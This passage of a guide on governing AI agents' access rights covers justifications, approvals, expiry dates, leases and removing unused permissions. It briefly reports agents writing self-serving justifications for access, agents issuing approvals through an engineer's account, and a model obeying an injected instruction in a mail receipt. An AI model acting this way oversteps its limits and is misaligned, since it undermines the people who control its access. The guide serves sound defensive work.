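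Customers will still have billing problems on day 3,000, so no reviewer will ever find that the reason in the weak version has lapsed. The strong version gives a reason that will stop being true and identifies the people who will know when it does. If the billing team closes the incident on day 106, someone who has never heard of the support agent can read those four sentences and see that the access right should be removed.

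A good justification can also keep a reviewer from removing access that an agent still needs. A reviewer who saw only usage records might remove access to the finance report during a long gap between uses. A justification such as "The agent reads this report every 90 days to update its answers about pricing" prevents that mistake.

The drawback is paperwork. Ten fields for each of the support agent's six rights make 60 entries, and no single system holds them all. Kovrr points out that the identity system records which access it issued but often not the person behind it, while the systems an agent reaches record only what it opened. Software can fill in the agent, the resource, the operations, the start date and the evidence of use, but people have to supply the rest. If the procedure is too slow, they may bypass it. *How users bypass access control* examines that behaviour through the experiences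 of 118 people at a multinational company. An employee who pastes a personal API key into an agent's settings to avoid a form leaves the organisation worse off than if there were no form. It makes sense to ask for the full record where an agent can change data, move money or read something sensitive, and to accept a line or two for reading a public product catalogue.

### Owners for connectors and scopes

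Entra attaches sponsors to the agent's identity, which suits decisions about the whole agent, such as whether the company still wants it. Decisions about particular rights may need someone else. The head of customer support can judge whether the agent needs tickets and customer records, but may not know who else sees the finance report or what harm disclosing it would do. Rights within a single connector may also need different owners. If the payment connector has separate scopes for looking up charges and issuing refunds, the head of support could reasonably answer for the lookups while the finance department insists on answering for the refunds.

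The agent's accountable owner should answer for all its rights by default, with someone else named only where that owner couldn't judge the need. This leaves fewer records to go out of date when people leave than naming a separate owner for every scope would. The support agent would probably need someone else to answer for two of its six rights, the refunds and the finance report.

Unused access is harder to spot and remove when agents share a connector. Suppose the company also has a returns agent that issues refunds every day through the same payment credential. The support agent hasn't issued a refund since day 104, but the credential's records show daily refunds, so the right to issue them looks well used. The support agent's owner can't remove that right from the credential without breaking the returns agent. The returns agent's owner needs the right and has no reason to think about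 who else can use it.

The best remedy is to give each agent its own credential. Each owner can then remove what their agent doesn't need, and the logs show which agent did what. Where the outside system allows only one credential, someone should own the connector and keep a list of the agents that use it, with each agent's purpose and accountable owner. The connector's owner can remove a right only when no agent on the list needs it. Until then, the company should treat each agent as having every right the credential grants, unless a separate control limits what that agent can call.

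Some platforms make agents share access by default. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and an agent gets its own identity only when it is published. The sponsor of the shared identity therefore answers for colleagues' experiments as well as their own, and a permission granted for one experiment is available to all of them.

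### Who wrote the justification, and who approved it?

Kovrr objects that requesters write their own justifications. This is already a problem with employees, but agents make it worse. Entra lets an agent request an access package for itself, and a language model that has just been refused access can produce a fluent business reason for it. That fluency is no evidence of need, since the model wrote the reason to get the access. An agent could easily have written the strong justification above, including the figure of 1,800 customers.

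So the approver should check the justification against something the requester did not write. For the refund right, the approver could check that the billing team's incident report exists. Only the strong version allows this kind of check, because the weak one makes no claim that evidence could contradict. An agent may draft the justification, as long as a person who knows the business confirms the facts and signs it.

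A name in the approver field doesn't prove that the named person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied approvals of code changes at a financial-technology startup where coding agents worked through the account of the lead engineer, who was also the study's author. During the period when the company required approvals, agents issued every approval that came from this account. An agent had submitted the approval on file for 71 merges into the main version of the code. The account records showed which account had approved each change, and transcripts showed which approvals came from agents, but neither showed who had decided. The study covers one company, and its author was unusually candid, but any organisation whose agents can act through employees' accounts could have the same gap in its records, including its records of who approved an agent's access.

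An approver therefore needs to act through an account that no agent can use. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which considers agents that draft shared-data policies, goes further and proposes tying each approval to the exact text the person saw, so that publication fails if anyone changes the draft afterwards. For a connector, this would prevent an approval to read one folder from being used to grant access to the whole drive.

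### Do reviewers read what they approve?

In an access review, a person periodically checks existing rights and keeps or removes each one. Many organisations run these reviews because regulations require them, but they seem to remove very little. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the rights they examined. The average estimate from ten specialists interviewed for the paper was that 22.8% of rights in medium and large organisations are excessive. That estimate is based on opinion and is not specific to the organisation in the case, so the two figures can't be combined into a miss rate. But if it is even roughly right for that organisation, the reviewers missed most of the rights they should have removed. Both figures concern employees' access, and there is no equivalent figure for agents.

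Reviewers tend to rubber-stamp access because they have their own jobs to do, the lists are long, and the names of rights are often obscure. Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, also attributes rubber-stamping to long lists with little context. Requiring a written reason may not help much. One of Baumer's interviewees required reviewers to enter a note for each right, and one reviewer filled every box with question marks.

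Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests what might help. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and a list of 160 rights, of which 80 were unneeded. On average the participants took 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per right. Their average results work out to removing about 61 of the 80 unneeded rights, but also about 9 of the 80 needed ones. This is far better than 1.2%, although participants risked nothing by removing rights in a fictional department, and half of the listed rights were unneeded. The clearest difference from ordinary practice is that every participant had a page explaining what each team did. Interviews for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) also indicated that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their rights and the history behind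 them. AuthzMap, a review screen built on that finding, made reviews more efficient in most of the scenarios its designers tested, according to LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*. For an agent, the connector record would have to supply that context.

The experiment also tested preselected answers. One group saw "keep" preselected for every right, another saw "remove", and a third had no preselection. Both preselected groups were quicker than the third. The "remove" group kept fewer rights than the group with no preselection (51.8% against 57.8%), but the share of unneeded rights among those they kept was no lower (22.9% against 21.0%). They also wrongly removed more of the needed rights. In each preselected group, one participant accepted the default for all 160 rights. Preselecting removal seems to make people remove more rights without improving their judgment of which ones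 are needed.

More approvers might catch some of these errors. *Subjects, Not Authors* recommends two approvers for flagged changes, a display that shows only what has changed, and a limit on how many flagged changes one person may act on in a given period. The limit makes a growing queue visible before reviewers start approving changes without checking them. But each further approver rejects some valid requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) measured this with language models reviewing permitted and forbidden operations. Two models in sequence approved 586 permitted requests and no forbidden ones. Adding a third reduced the permitted approvals to 502, so it blocked 84 valid requests when there were no wrong approvals left to prevent. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a second approver is easier to justify for refunds than for tickets.

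Records of use give a reviewer evidence besides the requester's written justification. Microsoft has been previewing an assistant that reads sign-in activity and recommends which access to remove, but Bawa gives no figures on whether its users make better decisions.

When an owner never responds, most organisations let access continue, which rewards the owner for ignoring the question. Entra does the opposite for access packages with an end date, which lapse if the sponsor does nothing. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party tracker of Microsoft's documentation, records that Microsoft has also been previewing policies that require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically, with notifications, grace periods and enforcement. In May 2026, Microsoft staff still described such reviews as manual (Microsoft, 2026).

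Baumer's results on preselected removal are a reason for caution, since removal by default will take away some rights that an agent needs. But when nobody replies, removing a right doesn't override a reviewer's decision to keep it. People also notice a wrong removal much sooner than a right that should have been removed. The company can limit the damage by reminding the accountable owner, then asking the data owner, and then suspending the right for a few weeks before deleting it. If the support agent's refund right had gone through that sequence after day 120, probably nobody would have complained.

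## How do expiry dates limit what an agent can reach?

An expiry date ends the support agent's refund right unless somebody asks to keep it. Without one, the agent keeps the right until somebody takes it away, and after day 104 nothing prompts anyone to do so. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey covering 435 works, found mechanisms for granting and checking agents' permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

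### Tokens, grants and identities

An agent whose token expires within the hour often keeps its access, because the token, the grant and the agent identity each have their own lifetime. In Microsoft Entra, these lifetimes differ widely.

| | Lifetime in Entra | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Usually 60 to 90 minutes | The agent obtains another |
| Grant | Until its end date, if it has one | The agent can no longer obtain that right |
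| Agent identity | Until somebody disables or deletes it | The agent loses every right it held under that identity |

An agent that acts for a user may hold a Microsoft refresh token, which lasts 90 days by default. But each use produces a new token, and Microsoft sets no limit on how long these renewals can continue. An agent that uses its token at least once every 90 days can therefore keep its access until somebody revokes it.

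An agent with its own identity can renew its access without a user. In Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*, the agent's blueprint presents a credential, such as a certificate, and Entra returns an intermediate token, which the agent identity exchanges for an access token. The software can repeat these steps for as long as the credential works and the grant remains in force. If the support agent ran continuously from day 90 to day 300 on tokens lasting 75 minutes, it would use about 4,000 of them. It would keep the refund right throughout, even though every token expired on time.

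Short-lived tokens are still useful because they limit how long a thief can use a stolen token and how long access continues after a grant ends. A token issued a minute before the grant ends may keep working until it expires. Some Entra tokens last up to 28 hours, although the service can revoke those almost immediately after certain events, such as an administrator disabling the account.

Changing a password may not end an agent's access either. According to Microsoft, refresh tokens issued to a confidential client (an application that can store a secret securely, usually because it runs on a server) keep working after the user changes their password. They stop working when the user or an administrator revokes them.

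OAuth has no standard way to tell an application when its authorisation will end. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, proposes that the server report how long the application may leave a refresh token unused and how long the user's authorisation has left. In Watson's example, these periods start at 7 days and 10 days. If the application refreshes on day 2, they become 7 and 8. If it refreshes on day 7, both become 3, because the refresh token must not outlast the authorisation. Access ends on day 10, however often the application has refreshed. The proposal is a working draft, so an organisation can't assume that its connectors behave this way.

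Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity stable and putting time limits on its rights. This is sensible because a new identity for each task would need a new sponsor and scatter the agent's activity across many accounts. Letting a credential expire isn't a good substitute for ending a grant, because many agents can share one blueprint and would all lose access together.

### An access package from request to lapse

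Entra can put an end date on a grant through one of the access packages described earlier. An administrator chooses what the package contains, who may request it and whether requests need one, two or three stages of approval. The administrator also sets when access ends, and Microsoft's *Change lifecycle settings for an access package in entitlement management* lists four options: a date, a number of hours, a number of days up to 3,660, or never.

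Suppose the company creates a package containing only the refund right, with a limit of 90 days. On day 90, the head of customer support, who is the agent's sponsor, requests it. Entra emails the finance director the justification and any dates the sponsor asked for, and she has to give a reason for her decision. She approves the request the same day, so the right ends on day 180. If no approver responds to a request before the deadline, it expires and the sponsor must submit it again.

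As that date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor. According to Microsoft's general instructions, which are worded for employees' access, the emails go out 14 days and one day before the end, which would be days 166 and 179. The head of support can request an extension if the package allows one. If he doesn't, the agent loses the right on day 180 and needs a new request to get it back.

Several settings can weaken this process. Approval for extensions is optional, and without it the head of support can extend the refund right without asking the finance director. Changing the expiry period doesn't alter the end dates of requests that are already approved or pending, so a company that replaces "never" with 90 days must still deal with the agents that already have access. Reminders to extend access may also be off. The edition of Microsoft's *Request process and email notifications in entitlement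 management* for its Chinese cloud lists them as disabled by default. A test package that expires in a few days would show whether the sponsor receives any notices.

Rights that the company expects to need for different lengths of time should go in different packages. If the company had put the refund right in the same package as the ticket rights, the sponsor would have to renew them together, and the agent would keep the refund right for as long as it answered tickets.

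Access packages also don't cover everything an agent can reach. An agent's package can't include SAP roles or SharePoint Online site roles, and the process doesn't cover an API key that somebody pasted into a connector. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that rights assigned directly to an agent have no expiry date or approval step. It rates the effort of setting up packages as medium.

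### How long should a grant last?

If every right expires after 90 days unless renewed, and nobody renews the two that the support agent no longer needs, its refund right ends on day 180 and its shared drive access on day 240. The agent holds the refund right unused for 76 days and the drive access for 85. By day 300, that makes 161 unused days in total, compared with 341 without expiry.

The drawback is having to renew the four rights the agent does need. The two ticket rights each come up for renewal on days 91, 181 and 271, customer records on days 130 and 220, and the finance report on day 290, for a total of nine renewals. The table compares this with other rules.

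| Expiry rule | Idle days, refunds | Idle days, drive | Total | Renewals of needed rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 145 | 341 | 0 |
| 90 days for every right | 76 | 85 | 161 | 9 |
| 30 days for every right | 16 | 25 | 41 | 29 |
| 14 days for refunds, 7 for the drive, 90 for the rest | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Shortening the period for every right from 90 to 30 days removes another 120 idle days but adds 20 renewals. Setting short periods only for the two temporary jobs leaves two idle days, fewer than the 30-day rule, and needs no more renewals than the 90-day rule. The company could cut the renewals to three by letting the two ticket rights last a year, since nobody is likely to refuse to renew them while the agent still answers tickets.

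The 14-day and 7-day periods rely on hindsight, because on day 90 nobody knows that the agent will issue its last refund on day 104. The connector record in the previous section gave day 120 as the end date, which leaves 16 idle days and some room for the billing problem to take longer than expected. That is still much better than 76 idle days, and setting that date only required somebody to ask how long the job would last. A standard 90-day period is more useful for continuing work, where no one can name an end date.

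These figures also depend on the owner letting the unneeded rights lapse. If he renews the refund right on day 180 without thinking about it, it stays open until day 270, and its idle time rises from 76 days to 166. A company with 200 agents like this one would have 1,800 renewals in 300 days under the 90-day rule, or six a day. Under the 30-day rule it would have about 19 a day, and owners would probably make worse decisions.

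### When the end date arrives

An end date works only if the system checks it when the agent acts. Suppose a support agent's right to issue refunds ends at midnight. The agent confirms at 23:58 that it has the right, spends four minutes looking up charges and then submits a refund. If the payment system relies on the earlier check, it will pay the refund even though the right has expired.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking the approval in the same operation that makes the change permanent. In one experiment, coding agents were preparing a software release when its approval was withdrawn without their knowledge. All 12 unauthorised releases went out when the publishing service checked only that the release hadn't changed, but none did when it checked the approval at the moment of publication. In 11 of the 12 cases where this check blocked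 the release, the agents then published to a staging environment, which their instructions named as the fallback. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

An expiry date can also stop work that ought to continue. Under the 90-day rule, the agent's access to the finance report ends on day 290, the day the agent next needs it. If the agent tries to read the report that morning and the owner doesn't renew access until the afternoon, the agent may go on answering pricing questions from old figures, and customers won't know. Watson expects such interruptions to be worst for applications that run in the background, where no user is present to renew access. Many agents work this way. A 100-day period would cover the reading on day 290, and a notice to a second person would help if the owner is on holiday.

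The company should also decide what the agent does when an access right expires. In the tool-choice studies described earlier, many of the models switched to more powerful tools after an error. Those errors had nothing to do with permissions, so a clear message that access has expired may have a milder effect. Even so, the company shouldn't leave the choice to the model. Santos-Grueiro's result suggests naming a fallback in the agent's instructions, such as passing the ticket to a member of staff.

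Automatic renewal is a simpler way to prevent outages. A script could extend every grant the day before it ends, but this would restore standing access and fill the records with end dates that never take effect. The same thing happens if an agent can request its own package without approval. This may be acceptable for reading tickets, because the agent uses that right every day and the harm is limited, but a person should decide on each renewal of the right to issue refunds. A company could instead renew only the rights that an agent has used recently, but that is inactivity expiry, which can fail in other ways.

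### Leases and just-in-time access

Even a 14-day grant lets the agent issue refunds at night and while it is answering questions about passwords. A lease gives an agent access for one task or step and withdraws it afterwards. In many security products, a similar arrangement is called just-in-time access. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the system should issue a right only after the agent proposes a specific action and the system checks it against policy. The agent needs a credential to make that request, but the credential should prove only which program is making it. If it also carried broad rights, the leases would achieve little.

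Designs differ in what ends a lease. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes IntentCap, in which some leases expire after a single use and a fixed program outside the model accepts or refuses each lease. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues limit read access to 60 minutes and write access to 20. The agent can give up a right early, but the issuer withdraws it at the deadline whether or not the agent cooperates. The researchers haven't yet tested how well this works.

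Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, offer a way to measure what leases change. They divide a task into steps and count, at each step, the rights that the agent could use but doesn't need. Let A(t) be the rights the agent can reach at step t and N(t) the rights that step needs. Adding up the surplus over all the steps gives the total exposure:

total exposure = Σ |A(t) − N(t)|

This includes rights granted too early and rights the task never needs, neither of which is privilege creep. Stale exposure counts only rights that an earlier step needed and no remaining step does. If F(t) is everything needed from step t onward and H(t) is everything needed before it, then:

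stale exposure = Σ |(A(t) − F(t)) ∩ H(t)|

In their three-step example, which is small enough to check by hand, an agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each step needs one access right.

| Policy | Surplus while reading | While configuring | While messaging | Total exposure | Stale exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rights from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
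| Each right added when needed, none removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A lease for each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies have the same stale exposure. The right to read is stale during the second step, and the rights to read and configure are stale during the third. Adding rights only when the agent needs them removes the early exposure but none of the privilege creep.

Yu and colleagues then applied four policies to 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. Full Access gives the agent every right in the workflow's field. Static Task Scope gives it all the rights for the task at the start. Monotonic On-Demand adds each right when a step first needs it and never removes one. Step Lease gives it only the current step's right.

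| Policy | Mean total exposure | Mean stale exposure | Mean rights left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison used no language model, and most of the figures follow from the lengths of the workflows. If every one of T steps needs a different right, Static Task Scope has T − 1 surplus rights at each step, or T(T − 1) in total, and half of that total is stale. For workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, the totals are 12, 20, 30 and 42, with an average of 26. The table therefore illustrates the definitions more than it reveals anything new about agents. It is still useful because it shows that a company could replace full access with well-chosen rights for each task, reduce its total exposure by more than three quarters, and still have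 exactly as much privilege creep as before.

Monotonic On-Demand also resembles the way Model Context Protocol clients keep their earlier scopes when they request a new one. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the latest version of the protocol clarifies this behaviour and how clients can request refresh tokens, to support long-running agents.

### A lease against a malicious instruction

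Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail system. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the approved reply contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address.

The model tried to follow the instruction in all 12 of those runs. Under the three policies that left the right to send in place, it sent the second message in all nine runs. Under Step Lease, the system refused the second message in all three runs, and the model went on to archive the original message. The model completed its assigned steps in all 24 runs. The lease did not make the model more suspicious, but it had removed the right to send that the instruction relied on.

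The test used one model, one workflow and one malicious instruction, and the three repetitions under each policy gave the same result. The timing of the instruction also favoured the lease. If the instruction had been in the message the model read at the start, the model could have used its lease to write to the attacker, unless the lease also fixed the recipient. Santos-Grueiro's approach would cover that case, because each approval specifies the exact action and target.

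### What leases need in practice

Step Lease reaches zero exposure because Yu and colleagues specified in advance which right each step needs. They describe this result as an upper bound, since no deployed system has that knowledge. A real issuer has to infer which right is needed from the task and the agent's progress, and it is an open question how well software can do this. The agent stops working if the issuer grants too little, and some of the exposure returns if it grants too much. None of the 12 workflows uses a right twice, retries a failed step or branches, so the test also leaves out the situations in which it is hardest to choose the correct lease.

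Leases also multiply decisions. If the support agent handles 100 tickets a day and needs a lease for each of its three daily rights on every ticket, the issuer must decide on 300 leases a day, too many for a person to judge. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless, but someone who nearly always says yes will find it hard to stay alert for the rare request they should refuse. A company will have to approve routine leases automatically by rule and keep human approval for a few consequential ones.

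Ending an agent's access to a document doesn't remove what the agent has already read. A support agent that opened the finance report an hour ago may still have the contents in the text it is working from, and can repeat them in an answer to a customer. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the agent as holding sensitive data until the system discards that text, even if its access ended long before.

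Leases can also hide privilege creep in the rules that approve them. Suppose that, instead of giving the support agent a standing refund right, the company had written a rule on day 90 that automatically grants a refund lease whenever the agent is handling a billing complaint. After day 104, the agent would hold no refund right between tickets, and a measurement of stale exposure would detect nothing. But on day 300 the agent could still obtain the right within seconds, because the rule written for a billing error in the spring would still be active. The company should give that rule an end date too, such as day 120.

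## How can unused rights be removed without breaking the agent's work?

Inactivity expiry removes a right after a set period without use. Nobody has to predict when the support agent will finish issuing refunds, because the period restarts with each refund. But between uses, a rarely used right looks the same as one the agent no longer needs.

Suppose the company removes any right that goes unused for 60 days. The agent loses the refund right on day 164 and access to the shared drive on day 215. It also loses access to the finance report on day 260, so the job on day 290 fails. A 120-day limit keeps the report available, since the agent reads it every 90 days, but leaves the other two rights open for twice as long after their last use.

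| Inactivity rule | Refund right ends | Drive access ends | Idle right-days by day 300 | Finance report on day 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 341 | Available |
| 120 days for every right | Day 224 | Day 275 | 240 | Available |
| 60 days for every right | Day 164 | Day 215 | 120 | Removed on day 260 |
| 20 days for refunds, 30 for the drive, a declared schedule for the report | Day 124 | Day 185 | 50 | Available |

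A company that sets one limit for every right has to make it longer than 90 days to protect the finance report, and even a 91-day limit leaves 182 idle right-days. The same limit then applies to the right to move money, even though it was chosen to suit the agent's least frequent job.

The last row avoids this by setting periods according to risk. Refunds get a short period because misuse costs money, and because an agent working through a backlog will rarely go 20 days without issuing one. The right to read the finance report needs no inactivity limit if the connector record lists a read every 90 days, with the next due on day 290. The company then suspends the right only if the agent misses a scheduled date by, say, 10 days. An owner could invent a schedule to keep a right, but the company would find out when the agent first missed a date.

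Inactivity limits also work alongside end dates. The refund right's end date in the connector record was day 120, four days before the 20-day inactivity limit would have removed the right. If the owner had guessed day 180 instead, the inactivity limit would still have ended it on day 124.

### A removal procedure

1. List every right the agent can actually use, including those it gets through groups, shared credentials and rules attached to the resource itself.
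2. Match the operations in the logs to this agent and, where possible, to the task it was doing.
3. Compare the rights with the operations, using a period suited to each right.
4. Notify the accountable owner before the period ends, giving the date of last use and the recorded purpose. With a 60-day limit, a notice about refunds on day 150 gives the owner two weeks to reply and still lets the right end on day 164.
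5. Suspend the right in a way that someone can reverse within minutes.
6. Watch for refused requests and for changes in how the agent works.
7. Delete the right and every credential that still carries it.

Suspension is worth the extra step because no period without use proves that an agent will never need a right again. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* argues that most security teams already know roughly which permissions are unused but lack a way to act without breaking something. Sonrai sells products in this area, but the explanation is plausible. Alibaba Cloud's *Govern permissions with Access Analyzer* offers the option to disable a user's login or access key instead of deleting the user. The method in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) could serve the same purpose for single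 rights. It leaves the existing policy unchanged and adds a statement denying the unused actions, so deleting that statement restores the access.

The length of the suspension matters too. If the company suspends the right for the finance report on day 260 and deletes it two weeks later, the failure on day 290 leads to a new request and approval. If the right is still only suspended, the owner can restore it that morning, and the job is much less late.

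Step 6 is harder with an AI agent than with an ordinary program, which usually produces the same error every time it needs the missing right. An agent may instead try a different tool, answer from old figures or tell the customer to phone. The company should therefore compare the tools the agent uses, and the number of tickets it hands to staff, before and after the suspension.

A refused request doesn't prove that the agent needs the right, either. In the tool-choice experiments described earlier, models turned to stronger tools after ordinary errors. If a refund is refused on day 200, the agent might have attempted it because the customer-records tool timed out or because a ticket contained a malicious instruction. The accountable owner should look at the ticket before restoring the right.

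### What AWS can detect

Programs on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually act through a role, which is an identity with policies that list the actions it may perform. IAM Access Analyzer, a tool in AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) service, reports roles, access keys and passwords that have gone unused for a period the organisation chooses. For active roles, it also reports unused permissions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer simplifies inspection of unused access in your organization* describes a role with permission to perform 148 actions on a database service it hasn't used for 200 days.

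Access Analyzer recommends a narrower policy but doesn't remove access itself. A person has to compare the recommended policy with the current one and apply it. AWS (2024) added step-by-step recommendations that security teams can forward to developers. The available periods and levels of detail vary between features.

| AWS feature | Period | What it shows | Does it change access? |
|---|---|---|---|
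| Last-accessed information | At least 400 days for services | Services used, and some management actions | No |
| Access Analyzer findings | Chosen by the organisation | Unused roles, keys, passwords and permissions | No |
| Security Hub findings | 90 days, fixed | The same four types | No |
| "Reduce permissions" in the console | Last 30 days | A proposed replacement policy | Only when a person applies it |
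| CloudTrail event history | Last 90 days | Individual logged requests | No |

The 30-day period can lead to the removal of rights that infrequent work needs. AWS's *Apply least-privilege permissions to a role created automatically* warns that a permission for a quarterly job can appear unused. If the finance report were an AWS resource that the analyzer tracked, the support agent's access to it would look unused from day 230 until the agent read the report on day 290. A needed right would therefore be proposed for removal for 60 days out of every 90.

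AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a fixed 90-day period, which is only just long enough. Security Hub re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours and closes a finding when the role uses the permission again, so a finding about the report might appear on day 290 and disappear the next day.

For about 200 services, AWS reports which management actions were used, such as creating or deleting a storage container, but not which operations were performed on the data inside. An answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, confirms that reading, writing and deleting objects in its S3 storage service are excluded. If an agent reads files all day, the usage report can show that it used S3 but not whether it ever deleted anything. The company running the agent would need separate logs of data operations to find out. Policies that AWS generates from past activity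 have a similar gap. According to AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity*, for some services these policies name only the service, and a person must add the actions.

AWS also counts refused attempts as access to a service, so an agent that keeps trying something it isn't allowed to do makes that service look used. AWS's usage report leaves out PassRole, the permission to hand a role to another AWS service, and any access that comes from a policy attached to the resource itself. To see that resource-based access, an organisation needs a different kind of analyzer, which combines all the applicable policies to show what each role can do with selected resources, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

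All of this covers only AWS. If the support agent issues refunds through an outside payment company, the evidence has to come from that company's log.

For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends working through the findings every week and adding human reviews, which should be more frequent for agents that can change production data. It recommends human reviews because software can't tell whether upcoming work will need an unused permission.

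Removal matters more when a platform starts with broad access. In 2026 AWS introduced role manager, which creates roles automatically. For a function that runs a customer's own code, AWS can't know in advance which services the code will call, so role manager attaches the PowerUserAccess policy, which grants access to AWS services generally, but not to IAM or account settings. AWS advises customers to narrow these roles before going live. Switching role manager off doesn't narrow existing roles.

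### Netflix's Repokid and Android's permission reset

Netflix built a tool called Repokid that automatically removed unused AWS permissions. In an interview published by USENIX (2018), Netflix security engineer Travis McPeak said that the security team didn't work on most applications and couldn't know when one stopped needing a permission. Adjusting every application's permissions by hand would have left the team too little time for other critical work.

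Netflix gave new applications a basic set of permissions. Repokid then collected data on what each application did, removed unused permissions and reversed the change if it detected a failure, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. McPeak says in *Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise* that permissions for unused applications "converge to zero".

Repokid was less precise than that suggests. Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools* notes that it relied on usage data for whole services, so an application that only read files in S3 would keep any right it had to delete them. Netflix's *Repokid* page describes removing rights only from policies written directly into a role, not from reusable ones. The tool shows that Netflix was willing to remove access automatically and wanted a way to reverse mistakes. Its developers claim that applications converge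 to least privilege, but that doesn't tell us how often removals broke something.

Android has applied inactivity expiry to far more devices. Android 11 began resetting an app's permissions if the user hadn't opened the app for a few months. Bitdefender's *Google Prepares to Reset App Permissions on Billions of Devices* quotes Google's plan to extend this to older phones from December 2021, while XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices* (2021) gives a start date a month later. Android still has the feature, now combined with "hibernation", which also stops unused apps and deletes their temporary files.

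Android tells the user which apps it has hibernated, and the user can wake an app by opening it, according to the Android Open Source Project. Apps that administer the device and permissions that an employer has fixed are exempt. An app can also ask its user to switch the feature off, as the Android Developers Blog (2021) explains. *Android 12*, on billauer.co.il, reports a 90-day threshold on the writer's phone and complains that he could opt out for each app but not for the whole device.

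But Android measures whether someone uses the app, not whether the app uses each permission. Under a rule like that, the support agent would keep all six rights because it works every day. Android users are also holding the phone when an app asks for a permission again, whereas an agent running a job at night may have nobody to ask.

### Testing policies derived from logs

D'Antoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, tested whether software could use logs to narrow policies without blocking later work. They collected three months of logs from 11 roles in four AWS accounts, with roughly 65,000 to 322,000 requests per role. On average, their program removed 76% of the actions the policies allowed.

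The program generalizes from the requests in the log rather than just listing them. In one example, teaching assistants can read every file in a course's storage. The program narrows this to files in the autumn folder, where all the logged requests were. A policy that listed the exact filenames would be tighter, but it would stop teaching assistants from reading any new assignment a student submitted.

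Each narrowed policy was built from the early part of a role's log and tested against the whole log. Policies built from the first 5% of requests allowed every request for six of the 11 roles. With the first 10%, one role's policy allowed only 62% of requests, because some roles created resources early and deleted them or moved data later. Policies built from the first half of the log allowed every request for all 11 roles.

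That is encouraging for regular work, but a three-month log is too short to test infrequent work. A job that runs every 90 days would appear in it once or twice, and a yearly job would probably not appear.

The study also shows a risk of fully automatic removal. For another six roles, the researchers had their program write a statement denying the actions that AWS's findings listed as unused over 180 days. The program's first version wrote a statement that denied every action for all six roles, because the unused actions belonged to services whose names had nothing in common and the only pattern that covered them all was "any action". A person who saw that statement would have rejected it immediately. A more precise version reduced the allowed actions by 57% on average.

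Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, scored both kinds of error. They used 4.7 million log events from 38 people at a software company over 16 months, building each policy from one period and testing it on the next. They calculated two rates:

true positive rate = privileges used and granted ÷ all privileges used

false positive rate = privileges unused but granted ÷ all privileges unused

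A perfect policy scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. This test applies each policy to the support agent's rights at the end of day 260 and checks the result against the next 40 days. The 60-day rule scores 3/4 and 0/2, because it blocks the finance report and grants no surplus rights. The 120-day rule scores 4/4 and 1/2, because it still grants the shared drive. Removing nothing scores 4/4 and 2/2.

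Sanders and Yue compared two methods of granting access based on past use. The simpler one granted whatever people had used during the observation period. Lengthening that period reduced wrong refusals but increased surplus access. The other method used patterns in who made each request, what they did and under what conditions. With 30 days of logs, it could allow more of the needed access than the simpler method did with 120 days. Extending its logs to 60 days didn't improve its overall score.

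Both studies give more weight to frequent requests, which can hide the failure that matters most here, blocking a rare but necessary job. If the support agent handles 100 tickets a day and uses three rights on each, it makes 12,000 requests in 40 days, plus one for the finance report. A policy that blocks the report still allows 99.99% of requests. A company should therefore count failed jobs as well as refused requests.

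It is also unclear which results apply to AI agents. Sanders and Yue left out events from machines because machines behaved so consistently that simple methods were enough. An agent with a narrow, repeated job may behave as consistently. A general assistant that takes any request is probably closer to the people in their data, whose behavior varied widely.

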